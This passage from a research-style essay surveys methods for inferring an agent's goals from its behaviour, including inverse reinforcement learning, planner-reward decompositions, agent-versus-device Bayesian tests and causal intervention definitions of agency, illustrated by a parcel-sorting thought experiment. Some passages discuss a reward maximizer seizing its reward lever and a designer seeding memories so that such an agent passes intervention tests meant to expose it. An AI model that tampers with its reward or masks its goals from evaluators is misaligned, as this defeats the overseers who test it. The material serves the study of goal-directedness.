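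Gleave answered that optimization is a narrow type of implementation, and that a large collection of learned rules of thumb could produce similar behaviour. He didn't know how to infer that humans optimize except by watching what they do. Max Daniel agreed that nobody yet had a reliable way to recognize an optimizer from low-level facts about a system, but he wanted a better concept. He thought purely behavioural approaches had a poor record in psychology and the philosophy of mind.

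Gleave's objection shows that internal search can't be what makes a system dangerous, because table B is just as dangerous without it. But a tester only ever sees some of B's entries. Knowing that a search produced those entries, and what it searched for, would help the tester predict the rest. A definition based on internals can therefore be useful for prediction even if people ultimately care only about behaviour.

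### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Knowing an agent's goal would also help predict its behaviour in new situations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward function from its actions. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out a basic difficulty. If the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, so this reward function is consistent with any behaviour. In the sorting room, perfect sorting is consistent with a reward of 0 for every press, with 1 for correct presses and 0 for mistakes, and with 5 for correct presses and 4 for mistakes.

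A researcher can exclude the zero reward by requiring the observed policy to earn more reward than the alternatives. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes early work in which Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards in the sorting room depend on the light and the press, and must lie between 0 and 1, the widest margin comes from Welch's rule, which gives 1 for each correct press and 0 for each mistake. The method would give this answer for the reward maximizer, the utility maximizer, and a simple circuit that connects each light to a button.

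Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish several kinds of ambiguity. One is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change which policy is best, at least if the agent's actions can't change how long it lives. Other ambiguities disappear if researchers can observe optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Another arises if the agent may be irrational, and more observation doesn't necessarily remove it.

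### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

To describe this last ambiguity, Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ completely still has to work out both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. The planner corresponds roughly to what Dewey and Tyler meant by an agent's design, and the reward function to part of its configuration.

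Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that work for any policy:

- A planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything. This agent wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. This agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
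- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. This agent hates everything it does and always makes the worst choice.

The greedy pair is essentially Dewey's construction, offered here as an explanation of behaviour.

One might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude such pairs, but they turn out to be among the simplest. Any compatible pair contains enough information to calculate $\pi$, by applying the planner to the reward function. From $\pi$, a short program can build each of the three degenerate pairs. If this takes at most $c$ extra bits, then for every compatible pair $(p,R)$,

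$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

No explanation can therefore be more than $c$ bits simpler than the degenerate ones. A related problem is that if $(p,R)$ is compatible with $\pi$, so is a pair with the reward function $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before using $p$. The two pairs have nearly the same complexity, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

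The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how far the person's choices fall short of their wishes, and in which situations. For example, it would have to include that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person over time, so the explanation needs information that $\pi$ doesn't contain.

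Suppose each degenerate pair takes 10,050 bits to describe and the reasonable pair takes 10,500. A simplicity prior would favour each degenerate pair over the reasonable one by a factor of $2^{450}$. More observations wouldn't change this ratio, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, with evidence from psychology, that the reasonable pair is much more complex. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply, such as assumptions about which mistakes people make. Since people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions.

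The ambiguity is less serious for an artificial agent if the observer can read its code. An observer who learns from the code that the agent maximizes expected reward can rule out the reflex and the anti-greedy planner, but that knowledge doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

### More data and better assumptions

The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a thought experiment in which researchers have infinite computing power and can place a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, to see what they do. This uses Tyler's seeding as a test. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values. The essay's author suggested adding fake memories only from the present moment onward and keeping the real ones.

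The objection applies differently to AIXI. AIXI maximizes reward however it is seeded, but seeding changes what it expects to bring reward. A tester who gives the agent new memories therefore learns how a differently configured agent behaves.

Recent work tries to find better assumptions. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Background knowledge helps to decide. Suppose that 5% of shoppers like Ben want anchovies and the rest want tuna, and that 2% of those who want tuna pick up the wrong can. The probability that Ben wants anchovies is then

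$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 72\%.$$

If only 1% of such shoppers want anchovies, the probability falls to about 34%, although Ben has done exactly the same thing.

de Font-Reaulx also wants AI systems to infer values from other values. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An observer who concludes only that she values being vaccinated has missed the reason, and can't predict what she would do if the vaccine stopped working. A utility function has this limitation too, because it ranks outcomes without recording that one matters only as a means to another. This approach relies on people being mostly rational about means and ends, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann think necessary.

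The two agents in the sorting room differ in the same way. The reward maximizer sorts parcels as a means to reward, while the utility maximizer values sorted parcels for their own sake. As long as sorting brings reward, their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference.

### Agents and devices

Even a short record of behaviour can provide strong evidence about a system's design if the observer is willing to make assumptions. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare describing a system as a device, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Any system can fit either description, so they ask which one predicts its behaviour better.

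Whether to describe a system as an agent depends on whether a description of its goals is shorter than a description of its mechanism. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but describing the stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo may do no search at all, but "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

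Orseau and colleagues begin with even odds and apply Bayes's rule. If the device hypotheses together give the observed actions a probability of $M_d$ and the agent hypotheses give them $M_g$, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on the kind of square in front of it (one of six) and its last move (one of four). This gives 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons. Both devices and agents may make occasional mistakes.

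The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower number is better. The odds follow from the difference between the two numbers.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
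| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The results depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents can't change their goals, the odds were about a trillion to 1 that the triangle was a device. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 that it was an agent.

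A universal prior also limits how strongly behaviour can favour an agent over a device. If the device hypotheses include every program, one of them is an interpreter that can run any description of an agent. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. If that is 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never rise much above a million to 1, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes long computations, since the interpreter has to do all of the agent's planning.

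The same method can compare reward maximizers with utility maximizers. Suppose each agent in the sorting room does something other than its best action 1% of the time. For the first $L$ steps, both explanations give every action the same probability, so the odds stay the same. If the agent then pulls the lever, that action had a probability of 99% under the reward-maximizer explanation and at most 1% under the utility-maximizer explanation, so this one step shifts the odds towards the reward maximizer by a factor of at least 99. An observer who also considers a utility maximizer that values pulling levers will be less sure, though the prior will usually give this explanation less weight because its utility function has an extra clause.

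### Changing the mechanism

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a record of what a system did isn't enough to show that it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, and the record would make it look as if the rock was trying to, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

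Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to discover this, it should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time.

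To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenter can also make the chance of finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

An experiment of this kind could separate the two agents in the sorting room without offering either of them control of the reward channel. If the experimenter swaps the wires so that the left button sends parcels to the right, both agents will switch buttons once they know. The experimenter then disconnects the reward device from the bins, so that it gives rewards at random, and swaps the wires again. The utility maximizer will switch buttons again, because its utility still depends on the parcels reaching the correct bins. The reward maximizer has no reason to respond, because its presses no longer affect its reward.

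Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to. The theorem requires strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way, so that they don't switch policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to replace each mechanism with any deterministic rule, and the agents must know about the change.

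Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. A policy that stops learning after training usually isn't an agent either, but the training process is. AIXI keeps learning from its history, so it can adapt without retraining. A complete lookup table of AIXI's responses would adapt in the same way to any change that showed up in its observations, so this test can't reveal the difference that interested Block.

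Tallinn had suggested something similar in the discussion of utility functions. He compared a Bitcoin miner, which keeps trying numbers until a calculation gives a result below a threshold, with a program that repeats the same calculation ten times and stops. One can invent a utility function that rewards the second program for stopping after ten repetitions, but that function doesn't depend on the program's input. Tallinn wondered whether dependence on input might distinguish real utility functions from those merely fitted to behaviour.

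*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises several objections to Kenton's method. The method treats some variables as mechanisms but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Researchers can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, but the method finds an agent only if they include them. It also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it is too theoretical to apply in practice. The paper's own measure works with ordinary causal models and is based on how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still bases its account of "functional agency" on Kenton's definition.

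Tyler's designer could also prepare an agent for experiments like these. The seeded memories might include periods when the device gave rewards at random, each followed by a large reward for every parcel the agent had sorted correctly during that period. When the experimenter disconnected the device, the reward maximizer would expect another such delayed reward, so it would keep sorting and would switch buttons when someone swapped the wires, just like the utility maximizer. Although the experimenter had cut the link between parcels and reward, the agent would still predict one. The experimenter could discover this by running the test for longer than the memories had prepared the agent for, or by looking inside the agent to examine its predictions.
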